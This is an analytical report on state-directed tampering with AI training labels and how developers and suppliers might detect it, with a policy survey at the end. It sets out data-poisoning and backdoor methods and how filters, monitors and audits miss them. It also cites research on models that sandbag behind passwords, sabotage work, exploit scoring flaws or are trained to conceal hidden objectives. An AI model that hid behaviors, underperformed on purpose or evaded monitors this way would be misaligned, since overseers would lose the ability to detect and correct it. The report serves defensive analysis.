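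The manager's own ratings are essential when honest raters are in the minority. Dishonest raters could then imitate a group of honest ones in every respect except which items they praise, and the manager could not tell from the raters' scores alone which group was honest.

Let α be the share of honest raters, β the share of items the manager wants to keep, and ε the loss of average quality she will accept. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the work that the proof requires is

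ratings per worker ≈ 1 / (β·α³·ε⁴)

ratings by the manager ≈ 1 / (β·ε²)

If there are as many items as raters, the number of ratings needed from the manager and from each worker doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. If half the raters are honest and the manager wants the best half of the items, with a loss of at most 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, she has to rate about 200 items herself. Each worker would have to rate about 160,000, which is impractical. Steinhardt and colleagues think that the workers' number can probably be reduced, but that the manager's is already close to the minimum.

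The guarantee also concerns average quality. If 1 percent of the selected items were about the island and all of them were worthless, the average would fall by at most 0.01. To rule this out with the same method, the manager would need about 20,000 ratings of her own. If she knew in advance to worry about the island, she would do better to pick out the items about it and read them.

### Review by people and by AI

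Huang and Wang report that AI developers add their own final quality check to the supplier's human review. If a reviewer rechecks a random tenth of a labeler's work, she has a 41 percent chance of seeing at least one altered label when there are five, and a 99.5 percent chance when there are 50.

A reviewer who sees an altered label may not recognize it, because honest labelers disagree so often that she will also disagree with plenty of honest work. She needs to notice a pattern, which is hard if she sees only one or two of a labeler's answers about the island. A demonstration gives her more to check, such as dates and quotations. She is more likely to notice an invented treaty than the omission of a real one, especially if she knows little about the dispute.

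An AI reviewer can read every submission, and a state can't bribe or threaten it. It should be good at finding gibberish, missing sections and answers that contradict a reference. But its errors are less random than a tired person's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) cites research showing that AI judges' verdicts depend on the order of the answers and the wording of the prompt. Different judges also share training data and design, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

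A standard statistical formula shows how much this matters. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Five AI judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) addresses the problem by estimating which judges tend to err together, using a model that physicists developed for magnets.

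Colluding labelers exploit this same weakness, but here nobody has to collude. If the AI judges all learned one side's account of the island from the web, they could all reject honest labels that give the other side's case. A developer could use the judges to find unusual work for a person to examine, but their agreement on a political question is weak evidence that an answer is fair.

### Activity monitoring

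Mercor requires labelers to install a program called Insightful, which records their working time to the second and monitors their computer activity. 凤凰网 describes a television writer, identified as Chris, who got a pop-up asking whether he was still working if he did not type for several minutes. Mercor can dock labelers' pay for time the software classifies as unproductive. Companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent labelers from cheating by using AI.

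The records are not always accurate. Chris was afraid of losing his place on the project, so he switched the program off while he read instructions to appear faster, and kept working unpaid when a task took too long. A supplier that searched these records for suspicious behavior would find unusual behavior by many honest workers.

The best-known study of detecting hostile workers by their behavior, *Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014), examined 28,947 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, whose owners had taken paid jobs such as reposting spam. The workers' profiles looked ordinary, and more than three-quarters of the accounts had been active for at least a year. Their behavior was more revealing, because they had few conversations with other users, posted in bursts and kept unusually regular timing.

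A detector that combined 35 such features distinguished paid workers from ordinary users with 95 percent accuracy, rising to 99 percent for workers who had completed more than 100 jobs. Accuracy fell when the workers adapted. With complete knowledge of the detector, 99 percent of them could have escaped detection by changing five features each, though workers with only partial knowledge were much less successful. The websites that organized the jobs could do more damage, because they could corrupt the examples the detector learned from. A labeling supplier under a state's control would be in a similar position.

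Even an accurate detector produces many false accusations when few people are guilty. In one test, the best detector missed 3.4 percent of the paid workers and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of ordinary users. At those rates, a detector screening 1,000 labelers, 50 of whom were colluding, would flag about 48 colluders and 59 honest people.

Detection would probably be worse for labelers. The Weibo workers stood out because they did not use the service as ordinary people do, whereas a colluding labeler reads the same two answers as her colleagues, takes about as long and clicks on one of them. Hershkovitz writes that malicious labelers are particularly hard to detect when they mix accurate labels with false ones. That is plausible, but one of the studies he cites for the passage, *Man vs. Machine*, did not examine labeling.

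Monitoring is more useful against a person who operates many accounts. Accounts that share a device, a schedule or a typing style may belong to one person, whatever labels they submit.

### Spam at large suppliers

Some suppliers seem to have struggled with much cruder problems than careful tampering. Futurism describes internal Scale AI documents, obtained by the magazine Inc., about Bulba Experts, a program that helped train Google's AI systems and was supposed to employ specialists. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the program with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT. Scale still paid many of them.

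TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets in which Scale marked contractors as "high quality," "low quality" or "cheating." One file was titled "Good and Bad Folks," and others named people the company had banned by mistake. Anyone with the link could open the files and edit some of them. Someone might have been able to protect a colluding labeler, or get an honest reviewer removed, by changing a spreadsheet.

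AI-written work is now the more persistent problem. Suppliers strictly forbid it, partly because they sell the work as human expertise and partly because training on other models' output can make models worse. Employees of data companies said they constantly struggle to filter it out, according to an article translated by 凤凰网. Huang and Wang mention unconfirmed reports of experts in China's data industry lending their names to synthetic data.

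Careful tampering resembles AI-written submissions more than it resembles gibberish, because it is fluent, follows the required format and looks like the work of a competent person. If suppliers struggle to filter out AI-written work, they would probably also struggle to filter out tampering, which they have no software to detect and may not suspect. Suppliers do not appear to publish the share of AI-written work they catch, so outsiders cannot tell how much they miss.

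The Bulba episode is weaker evidence. It happened before the shift toward better-paid experts, and the documents exist because somebody at Scale noticed the spam. A supplier may also tolerate bad work because replacing it would delay an order. The episode shows that bad data could pass through a leading supplier for about a year, but it reveals little about how a current project would treat a suspected saboteur.

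### Bias and honest opinion

Any labeler should reject gibberish, but some can honestly prefer the slanted answer about the island. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that preferences vary with labelers' culture, expertise, fatigue and instructions, and that some tasks have no single correct preference. A labeler who grew up in one of the countries that claim the island may sincerely regard her government's account as fact. Her labels could be identical to those of a colleague who takes orders from that government.

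Suppose 30 percent of honest labelers would choose the slanted answer, and each of 1,000 labelers judges one island comparison. Without interference, about 300 would choose the slanted answer, and chance would typically move the total up or down by about 14. Twenty colluders would raise the expected total to 314, well within the normal range. A hundred would raise it to 370, too many to attribute to chance. But the supplier would recognize this only if it already knew the honest figure was 30 percent.

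Checking individual labelers would not help, because one label reveals almost nothing about the person who gave it. Random assignment makes a single subject harder to capture, as the earlier calculations showed, but it also makes colluders harder to identify. On a dedicated team, each labeler judges many island comparisons. An honest labeler with a 30 percent chance of choosing the slanted answer on each comparison would choose it five times in a row only 0.2 percent of the time. Reviewers could therefore spot a colluder quickly, but they might also flag a labeler who sincerely holds nationalist views.

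Comparing labelers from different countries has the same drawback, since labelers of one nationality may agree because a state recruited them or because they had similar schooling and read similar newspapers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that labelers' working conditions can also push their choices in a consistent direction. A slant that all the labelers at one site share could therefore come from a government, a local view of history or a manager who sets impossible deadlines.

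Consistency tests could even favor colluders. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels do not record a settled opinion, because people often make up a preference on the spot. They say this is common on questions of value. A colluder following instructions does not have to make up a preference, and so will give the same answer every time.

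Removing inconsistent labelers also changes the result. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed them from existing datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent labelers had not been making random errors that canceled out. A supplier that filtered its workforce this way could therefore shift a model's values unintentionally, and a few disciplined colluders would have more influence among the labelers who remained.

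A developer can avoid some of these problems by asking narrower questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends specific policies and labels for individual rules where helpfulness and safety conflict. In the island example, labelers would record whether an answer states both countries' claims and whether it presents ownership as settled, instead of choosing the answer they prefer. Those questions have checkable answers, so gold questions and agreement scores would work much better. The developer would have to decide in advance what a fair answer contains. Some bias would still get through, because an answer can state both claims but argue well for only one.

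## What can be caught after the labels are delivered

Once a developer has the labels, it can run checks that a single supplier can't, such as comparing one supplier's work with another's and testing the resulting model. But in published experiments, automatic filters missed most tampered preference labels. Auditors have been good at detecting misbehavior in models that showed it openly, but poor at detecting it in models built to hide it.

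### Looking for outliers

The easiest check is to search the data for statistically unusual labels. Most filters that do this were designed for image classifiers, where tampered examples tend to form a distinct group. Wu and colleagues tried two on a language reward model with 0.3 percent of its labels flipped. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried four on DPO data, 5 percent of which was poisoned.

| Filter | What it removes | Result at 0.3% | Result at 5% |
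|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | examples that lie far out along the data's main direction of variation | no real effect | tampered examples did not stand apart |
| Gradient clusters | small groups of examples that push the model in an unusual direction | not tested | mostly tampered groups held only 1 to 5 examples |
| High loss | examples that a trained model fits worst | no real effect | missed most tampered examples |
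| Low loss | examples that a trained model fits best | not tested | caught about 60% in one kind of attack |

The 60 percent is the best of these results, but it applies only when the attacker chose comparisons by how strongly a clean model favored the right answer. The same filter missed most of the tampering when the attacker chose comparisons at random or by another method. Wu and colleagues' high-loss filter also relied on knowing how many labels the attacker had flipped, which no real developer would know, because it removed one and a half times that many.

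Honest disagreement helps explain why such filters fail. When labelers agree with each other 73 percent of the time, each picks the less popular answer about 16 percent of the time, so a set of 100,000 labels contains about 16,000 honest labels that go against the majority. A thousand flipped labels would be hard to pick out among them. Tampered answers can also be hard to spot. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a language model write tampered answers that resembled the dataset's preferred ones, and they consider automatic detection ineffective against this attack.

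They think artificial trigger words are easier to find. If 100 of 100,000 prompts contained the same unusual sentence, a simple search for repeated phrases would find it, along with many stock phrases that honest labelers reuse.

### Screening the content

A developer can also use an AI model to check the training examples and flag harmful ones. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested two such screens, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 4 and a judge based on GPT-4o, on datasets that taught models seven false facts. Each screen checked 400 answers from each dataset. In the dataset flagged most often, which was about Brexit, Llama Guard flagged 2.25 percent of answers and the judge flagged 1.25 percent. In a set of bad medical advice, Llama Guard flagged 76 percent and the judge flagged 96 percent.

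Each false fact came in two versions, and the screens could not distinguish the version that made the model misaligned from the one that did not. A one-sided account of the disputed island would probably also pass, because it contains nothing that a harm classifier is designed to flag.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude could write examples that teach a small research model bad behavior without alerting a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and role-play. The result shows that a harmful dataset can pass this kind of screening, although Claude could practice against the monitor, which a labeler normally can't do, and Anthropic also uses other defenses.

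A model can learn to give harmful answers even when no single training example is at fault. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models gave unsafe or discriminatory answers after training on data that was appropriate in its original context, and warns that checking examples one by one may not be enough.

*Subliminal learning* describes a model that picked up traits from text written by another model, although the text had no visible connection with those traits. AI classifiers did not reliably detect the traits in the text, and the researchers found no sign of them when they read many examples. The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models, so a labeler who pasted in answers from an unrelated chatbot probably wouldn't cause it.

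An AI auditor can look for patterns across a dataset instead. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), GPT-5 samples roughly 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and reports any troubling patterns and how common they are. In one dataset, it estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the answers encouraged people to trust intuition over evidence. A slant on one subject would appear in a much smaller share of the examples. If 500 of 100,000 examples were slanted on the island question, a sample of 200 would contain one on average, too few to reveal a pattern.

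### Comparing suppliers, countries and languages

A developer that buys labels from several suppliers can send some comparisons to all of them and record each labeler's country and language. It can then check whether one group favors a particular answer unusually often. The main cost is paying for the same work more than once.

Suppose 30 percent of honest labelers choose the slanted answer about the island, and a tenth of one supplier's labelers collude to choose it. That supplier's rate would be 37 percent. The developer would need about 700 island labels from each supplier to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

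That calculation assumes the developer already suspects the labels about the island. If the developer tested 1,000 combinations of subject and country, the usual threshold would produce about 50 false alarms. A threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely would increase the number of labels needed to about 2,200 from each group. The dataset in the earlier example had only 1,000 comparisons about the island in total.

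Training a separate reward model on each supplier's labels might reveal more, because a reward model can score answers to any test question the developer writes. In an experiment by Baumgärtner and colleagues, clean and poisoned reward models both chose the better answer in about 72 percent of ordinary comparisons. The researchers then paired the dataset's preferred answers with similar ones that mentioned the attacker's subject in the way the attacker wanted. The clean model favored the attacker's version in 22 percent of pairs, while the models trained on data that was 4.6 percent poisoned favored it in 88 percent.

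These reward models had only 3 billion parameters, so training one for each supplier would be cheap for a large developer. A developer that uses DPO, which doesn't require a reward model, could train them just for this comparison. But the gap appears only if the test questions cover the manipulated subject and at least one supplier's labels haven't been manipulated. If a single team did all the labeling about the island, the developer would have no other labels to compare with that team's. A gap between countries may also reflect honest differences of opinion, and rented accounts can disguise where labelers live.

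### Tracing a behavior to training examples

If a developer notices that its model gives a strange answer, it can try to find the training examples responsible. One method calculates each example's gradient, the direction in which that example would push the model's weights, and looks for examples that push in the same direction as the unwanted behavior. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) presents a version designed for large datasets. Unlike content screens, it can link examples that look unrelated. For instance, examples of insecure code can push a model in the same direction as other kinds of harmful behavior.

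The best result for insecure code was an AUC of 0.865. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result is impressive for such different material, but a developer would still have to check many examples by hand. If the scores of good and bad examples followed bell curves of equal width, a developer willing to flag 5 percent of the good examples by mistake would catch about 47 percent of the bad ones. With 500 tampered examples among 100,000, it would have to read about 5,200 examples to find about 230 of the tampered ones.

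Calculating a gradient for every training example takes about as much computation as another pass through the data. The method also needs examples of the unwanted behavior, so it is more useful for investigating a suspected slant than for discovering one. A flagged example also does not prove bad intent. *Follow the Gradient* cites earlier work in which ordinary, widely used datasets weakened a model's safety training, apparently because of a small subset of the examples.

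### Training that tolerates bad labels

A developer can also try to limit the effect of tampered labels without finding them. Wu and colleagues tested ALIBI, a method that adds random noise to the labels before training and then uses Bayesian statistics to correct for that noise. On product recommendation data with 10 percent of the labels flipped, ALIBI reduced the success rate of attacks that promoted a product from 100 percent to about 60 percent, and of attacks that demoted one to about 40 percent. It had no effect on the attack against the language reward model, even though the attacker had flipped only 0.3 percent of the labels.

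A simpler correction assumes that a known share ε of labels is flipped at random. If a share q of the recorded labels favors an answer, the share of honest labels that favored it is

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Correcting for an overall error rate works for random mistakes but not for tampering concentrated on one subject. Suppose all honest labelers prefer the balanced answer about the island, and colluders flip 250 of the 1,000 island labels. The recorded share preferring that answer falls to 75 percent. The flipped labels are only 0.25 percent of the whole dataset, and correcting for that rate raises the share only to 75.1 percent. Setting the assumed error rate, ε, to 25 percent would restore the true figure for the island but distort the figures for other subjects. An answer that 84 percent of honest labelers prefer would be corrected to an impossible 118 percent.

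A developer can also make the model less responsive to all labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO was easier to poison when β, the penalty for drifting from the original model, was low and when the model was trained for more passes over the data. Raising β or making fewer passes would therefore offer some protection, but the model would presumably also learn less from unpoisoned labels.

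### Auditing the finished model

Auditors look for hidden behavior in a model by questioning it and sometimes examining its internal workings. Researchers test how well this works by deliberately planting such behavior in a model. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how it was scored.

Human auditing teams are scarce and can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviors in 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and trained the models not to admit to them. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a state might want.

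After each investigation, the auditor made ten guesses. Using only ordinary chat, the auditor got one of the guesses right in 35.5 percent of investigations. The most useful tool had another model write many passages of plain text for the audited model to continue, which raised the figure to 58 percent. Tools that examined the audited model's internal workings helped less.

The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. It averaged 51 percent for the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behavior, and 22 percent for the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sample conversations most closely resemble labelers' demonstrations.

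Tampering by labelers could be harder to find than these behaviors, because half of the 6,000 sample conversations demonstrated the behavior, far more than a small group of colluders could supply. It could also be easier to find, because colluding labelers might not be able to train a model not to disclose its behavior. The models in the benchmark often disclosed theirs when asked, before they were trained not to. Every model in the benchmark had a behavior to find, so the results don't show how often the auditor would flag a normal model.

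In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three of the variants sabotaged work for the company, and the other two were normal. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who did not know which models were which reviewed the results and classified all five correctly within two hours.

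Working alone, the automated agent caught only one of the three saboteurs. It usually flagged the incriminating conversations, but they were lost in averages over thousands of others. A slant on one subject could easily be lost the same way. These saboteurs were also easy targets, since nobody had trained them to conceal anything and some stated their intentions openly.

Auditors did much worse against opponents who were trying to fool them. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two deliberately did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were normal, but the team gave them odd, harmless habits as a distraction. A second team had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal workings. It classified only one of the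 five correctly and mistook all three normal models for ones that were underperforming on purpose. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Random guessing would get two or three right on average.

Removing the behavior was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The same training sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement did not reliably show that a model had been underperforming. A political slant would be harder to remove this way, because the developer would first have to know which subject was affected and what a fair answer looks like.

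### What the three aims leave to find

A general shift is the easiest of the three aims to detect because it changes the results of ordinary evaluations. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), an open 7-billion-parameter model initially gave aligned answers more than 95 percent of the time. After training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave a substantial number of misaligned answers. In the version trained on career advice, these were most common on questions about safety and harm, but also appeared on questions about everyday relationships and the model's view of the world. A developer would probably notice such a change without knowing its cause.

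A bias on one subject appears only when someone asks about that subject, as the unchanged accuracy of Baumgärtner and colleagues' reward models illustrates. Asking is inexpensive. Twenty questions on each of 500 disputes, in ten languages, would produce 100,000 answers, which a language model could grade. It is harder to decide what counts as a fair answer to each question, and the grader may itself have learned one side's account. Comparing the answers with the previous model's avoids the need for a standard but reveals only what has changed, so it may miss a bias if the same labelers worked on both models.

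Both kinds of test may miss a backdoor. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible triggers just two tokens long, so a developer can't try them all.

Having a model write the user's messages may reveal a backdoor's trigger more reliably than chatting with the model. Some models in AuditBench gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The auditor rarely discovered this through chat. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the cue. The auditor then succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one of the two types of model with weaker training against confessing, and in 14 of 16 on the other. The method might work less well on a backdoor learned from a few dozen examples.

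### Mixing suppliers and later training

Buying from more suppliers limits how much of the data one group can control. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 labelers produced a public safety dataset of about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs, so four malicious labelers could have poisoned nearly 6 percent of it. If a developer divided its island comparisons equally among four suppliers, a state that fully controlled one supplier would control 25 percent of them, which was still enough to shift Entezami and Naseh's small models.

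Mixing protects less well against a backdoor planted by demonstrations, because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found. Clarke and colleagues showed that more clean data can even strengthen a backdoor.

Using different suppliers for different training stages may help more. Baumgärtner and colleagues had a clean reward model choose among answers from a language model trained on poisoned data. It rarely picked answers that mentioned the attacker's subject until most of the available answers did. They therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the demonstrations.

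Later training can also suppress the effects of tampering that has already reached the model. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a roundup of research, reports that mixing in other data and training further on helpful, honest and harmless answers each reduce emergent misalignment on standard measures. Those measures may miss behavior that appears only after a particular cue. Sanderson and colleagues showed that the protection also depends on the later data being clean.

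Sanderson and colleagues warn that testing each stage separately gives false reassurance, because tampering that seems harmless at one stage can succeed when another stage is also poisoned. A backdoor introduced during DPO persisted more than one introduced through the demonstrations, and it survived into a later round of PPO with a poisoned reward model.

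## Government rules and contract terms for data suppliers

China has detailed national rules for labeling the data that trains generative AI, and some of these rules are meant to prevent data poisoning. The United States appears to have no general rule on who may label training data. American politicians argued about data suppliers for much of 2026, mainly because the suppliers were helping Chinese developers rather than because a foreign state might use labelers to influence American models.

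### China's labeling standard

The Chinese rules are in GB/T 45674-2025 (*网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范*), a security standard that the country's market regulator (国家市场监督管理总局) issued on April 25, 2025. It took effect on November 1. The standard lists data poisoning among the main problems it addresses, along with theft, leaks and unsafe content.

The standard requires whoever organizes the labeling to train labelers in the guidelines, the software and the relevant law, and to test them before they start work. Labelers must retrain and take another test at regular intervals or when the guidelines change substantially. The standard has no nationality rule and does not require background checks.

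It divides the work among four roles: labelers, reviewers who check the labels, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors who spot-check everyone else. The same person should not label and review on the same task. The arbitrator is an important safeguard for contested subjects, because two colluding labelers out of three could win a majority vote but could not overrule her. This authority also makes her the most useful person for a state to recruit.

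The standard requires stricter checks for examples that teach a model to respond safely. A reviewer must approve each one, and the supplier must discard the whole batch if more than 5 percent of its examples fail. For ordinary examples, the supplier checks a sample from every batch. It corrects inaccurate answers but discards the batch if it finds illegal or harmful content. Randomly chosen labelers who did not work on the batch must do these spot checks.

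The 5 percent limit is more useful against sloppy work than against careful tampering. If reviewers rejected 40 slanted answers in a batch of 1,000 safety examples, the supplier would correct them and keep the batch. Slanted answers that reviewers missed would not count toward the limit.

The record-keeping rules could help more. The labeling software must log who did what and when. For each correction, the supplier must record both versions, with the name of the person who made each one and the time. A supervisor could use these records to see whether one person had written all 40 rejected answers, or whether someone had changed labels after review.

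The letters GB/T mark the standard as recommended rather than compulsory. A commercial catalogue entry, *GB/T 45674-2025*, listed it as valid in March 2026. A companion standard gives developers a reason to follow it. That standard supports the registration and testing of AI services that can shape public opinion, and it refers to GB/T 45674 for labeling, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the companion standard's stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

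The Chinese government also influences what counts as a safe answer. According to the introduction to CSET's *National Standard of the People’s Republic of China*, safety in the draft labeling standard included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. Police research bodies helped write the final version, along with companies such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. If China were one of the countries claiming the disputed island, a reviewer might reject a balanced answer as unsafe. Procedures that protect a dataset from foreign governments could therefore also enforce the Chinese government's views.

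### Allied guidance and American procurement rules

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. This non-binding guidance recommends that organizations track where their data came from, keep a signed record of every change, and use digital signatures to confirm that a dataset is authentic.

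These measures would make it harder for an intruder to alter finished labels without anyone noticing. They would do little about a dishonest labeler, because a valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the label since she submitted it. The guidance discusses poisoning mainly as a problem with datasets collected from the web, and it sets no conditions on labelers' residence or citizenship.

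Some American rules restrict labelers indirectly, by limiting who may see the material. US arms-export regulations treat showing a foreign national controlled technical data about a weapon as an export, even inside the United States. Only people with a security clearance, nearly all of them US citizens, may see classified images. Because these rules exist to protect secrets, they do not apply to ordinary questions and answers used to train a commercial chatbot, even if the military later buys that chatbot.

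Congress addressed tampering more directly in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks that include insider threats and data poisoning. The section itself sets no rules on who may label the data or where.

### The dispute over Chinese customers

The dispute over suppliers' Chinese customers grew out of a Forbes report of August 5, 2026, which put the value of this trade at about $500 million a year. According to EconoTimes, two labeling entrepreneurs gave Forbes the figure and said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate is therefore secondhand, and it covers all kinds of labeling.

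Sales to Chinese customers matter much more to some suppliers than to others. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that AfterQuery has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers, and that Mercor got about 2 percent of its second-quarter revenue from them. Mercor's sales to them that quarter would be about $7 million if roughly 60 percent of its half-year revenue came in the second quarter.

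On November 11, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an investigation that linked nine suppliers, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and AfterQuery, to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk cautioned that the evidence and the type of work varied by company. It reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold Alibaba training environments for software engineering.

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican and former chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, demanded that data suppliers choose between Chinese customers and American government contracts. He told the New York Post that a company that wants government business "should not also be helping a Pentagon-designated Chinese military company" (King, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, 2026). Taken literally, his demand covers only Chinese companies on the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon added Tencent to that list in January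 2025.

How much this pressures a supplier depends on the value of its government work. Surge has had small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July, according to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese article that cites Forbes. In China, Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026) treated McCaul's demand as a sign of American anxiety about AI. Dagher argues that American officials can stop the sales under existing law.

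On November 20, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two House committees, released a report called "Beijing's AI Playbook". One of its five findings is that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). But the report is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models, and its case studies are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

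On December 5, Scale AI's Fenkell wrote that the company had turned down revenue under a long-standing policy of not selling data to Chinese developers or training models for them. He welcomed the committees' recommendation that Congress examine such sales, and argued that every data supplier serving the American military should make the same commitment. The policy may be sincere, but Scale sells to the military and competes with Mercor and Surge, so it would benefit from a rule that shut them out of defense work.

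The founders of Scale and Micro1, both competitors of Mercor, have criticized its sales to Chinese customers, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese customers but said they bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue. He denied helping them copy models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. His figure and the earlier 2 percent may cover different periods. The share could grow, since The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office next year and hopes to attract more Chinese developers.

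### Whether the dispute concerns tampering

The stated worry in this dispute is that American expertise will help a rival catch up, which is a concern even if nobody has altered a label. Fenkell writes that training data contains the knowledge of the people who made it and reveals where American AI is heading. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* similarly describes the Mercor breach as a threat to America's lead in specialized data.

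The committee chairs worry about foreign influence on Americans through finished Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee's April announcement of their investigation, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), cites federal tests in which leading Chinese models repeated narratives approved by the Communist Party far more often than American models did. Their November report also warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Those evaluations could also miss a slant introduced by labelers, but a ban on Chinese models would not affect labelers who work on American ones.

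McCaul's proposal would not affect them either. A supplier that gave up its Chinese customers could keep the same labelers in the same countries, with the same reviewers. It would no longer have to fear losing Chinese orders, but that matters little unless they bring in much more than 1 or 2 percent of its revenue. An office in Asia might matter more if it put managers with access to American projects under the authority of a government that wanted to influence them.

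The trade also gives American suppliers a way to influence Chinese models. According to EconoTimes, Mercor has said that its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a 397-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16 to 27 percent. These were honest tasks meant to improve a skill, and Mercor's account does not mention a purchase by Alibaba. Still, the result shows that fewer than 2,000 tasks from one supplier can noticeably change a large model. A Chinese official might reasonably worry about what an American supplier could put into such tasks if the US government asked.

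### Restricting and recording labelers

The table compares four measures that would deal with labelers more directly. Its ratings are judgments based on the routes and calculations described earlier.

| Measure | What it would hinder | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic-only labeling | police pressure on labelers abroad | bribery, rented accounts, intrusion | higher pay, fewer languages |
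| Deeper vetting | false identities, known ties to a government | recruits with clean records | delay, loss of privacy |
| Records of who labeled what | later edits, repeated tampering from one account | slanted labels that nobody questions | a database worth stealing |
| Labelers from different countries on each item | a state that controls only its own residents | disguised locations | more labels per item |

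A domestic-only labeling rule would raise costs least for expert work, much of which Americans already do. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, and 茄子 puts its second-quarter gross margin at 33 percent. If the rule raised average pay by 30 percent, Mercor would have to charge about 20 percent more to earn the same gross profit, or its margin would fall to about 13 percent. The increase would be much larger for routine work. Moving a job that pays $2 an hour abroad to the United States, where the federal minimum wage is $7.25, would more than triple its labor cost.

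A more serious objection to a domestic-only rule is that it could make tampering easier by reducing the number of labelers for some languages. If a developer has 40 labelers for a language and only seven live in the United States, the rule would lower the number who must collude to form a majority from 21 to four.

Such a rule would also increase demand for rented accounts. If suppliers shut out labelers in Kenya, for example, honest labelers there would have a reason besides higher pay to rent an American account, and suppliers would know even less about who was doing the work. State workers like North Korea's could evade the rule the same way.

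A rule based on nationality would be harder to defend than one based on residence. A government can threaten anyone living where its police operate, whatever their passport, but has less power over a citizen who left years ago. Nationality is also weak evidence of whether someone is colluding. If one labeler in 1,000 from a country worked for its government, excluding them all would take work from 999 honest people for each one who was colluding. Many of them would have few other sources of income, like the mother in Caracas whom Mushro describes.

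American law generally bars data suppliers from rejecting permanent residents or refugees as employees for lacking citizenship, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. Platform labelers who are independent contractors mostly lack this protection, so a supplier could exclude them more easily.

Vetting individuals is fairer, but it is hard to do when suppliers hire quickly for short projects. An investigation deeper than Mercor's background check could take months, and Katya's first project stopped two days after she began, according to 凤凰网. When she was offered another, she was asked to sign a contract and join an introductory video call 45 minutes later. Thorough vetting would make more sense for the few people who write guidelines, settle disagreements or manage the data, because each can affect far more labels and probably stays longer.

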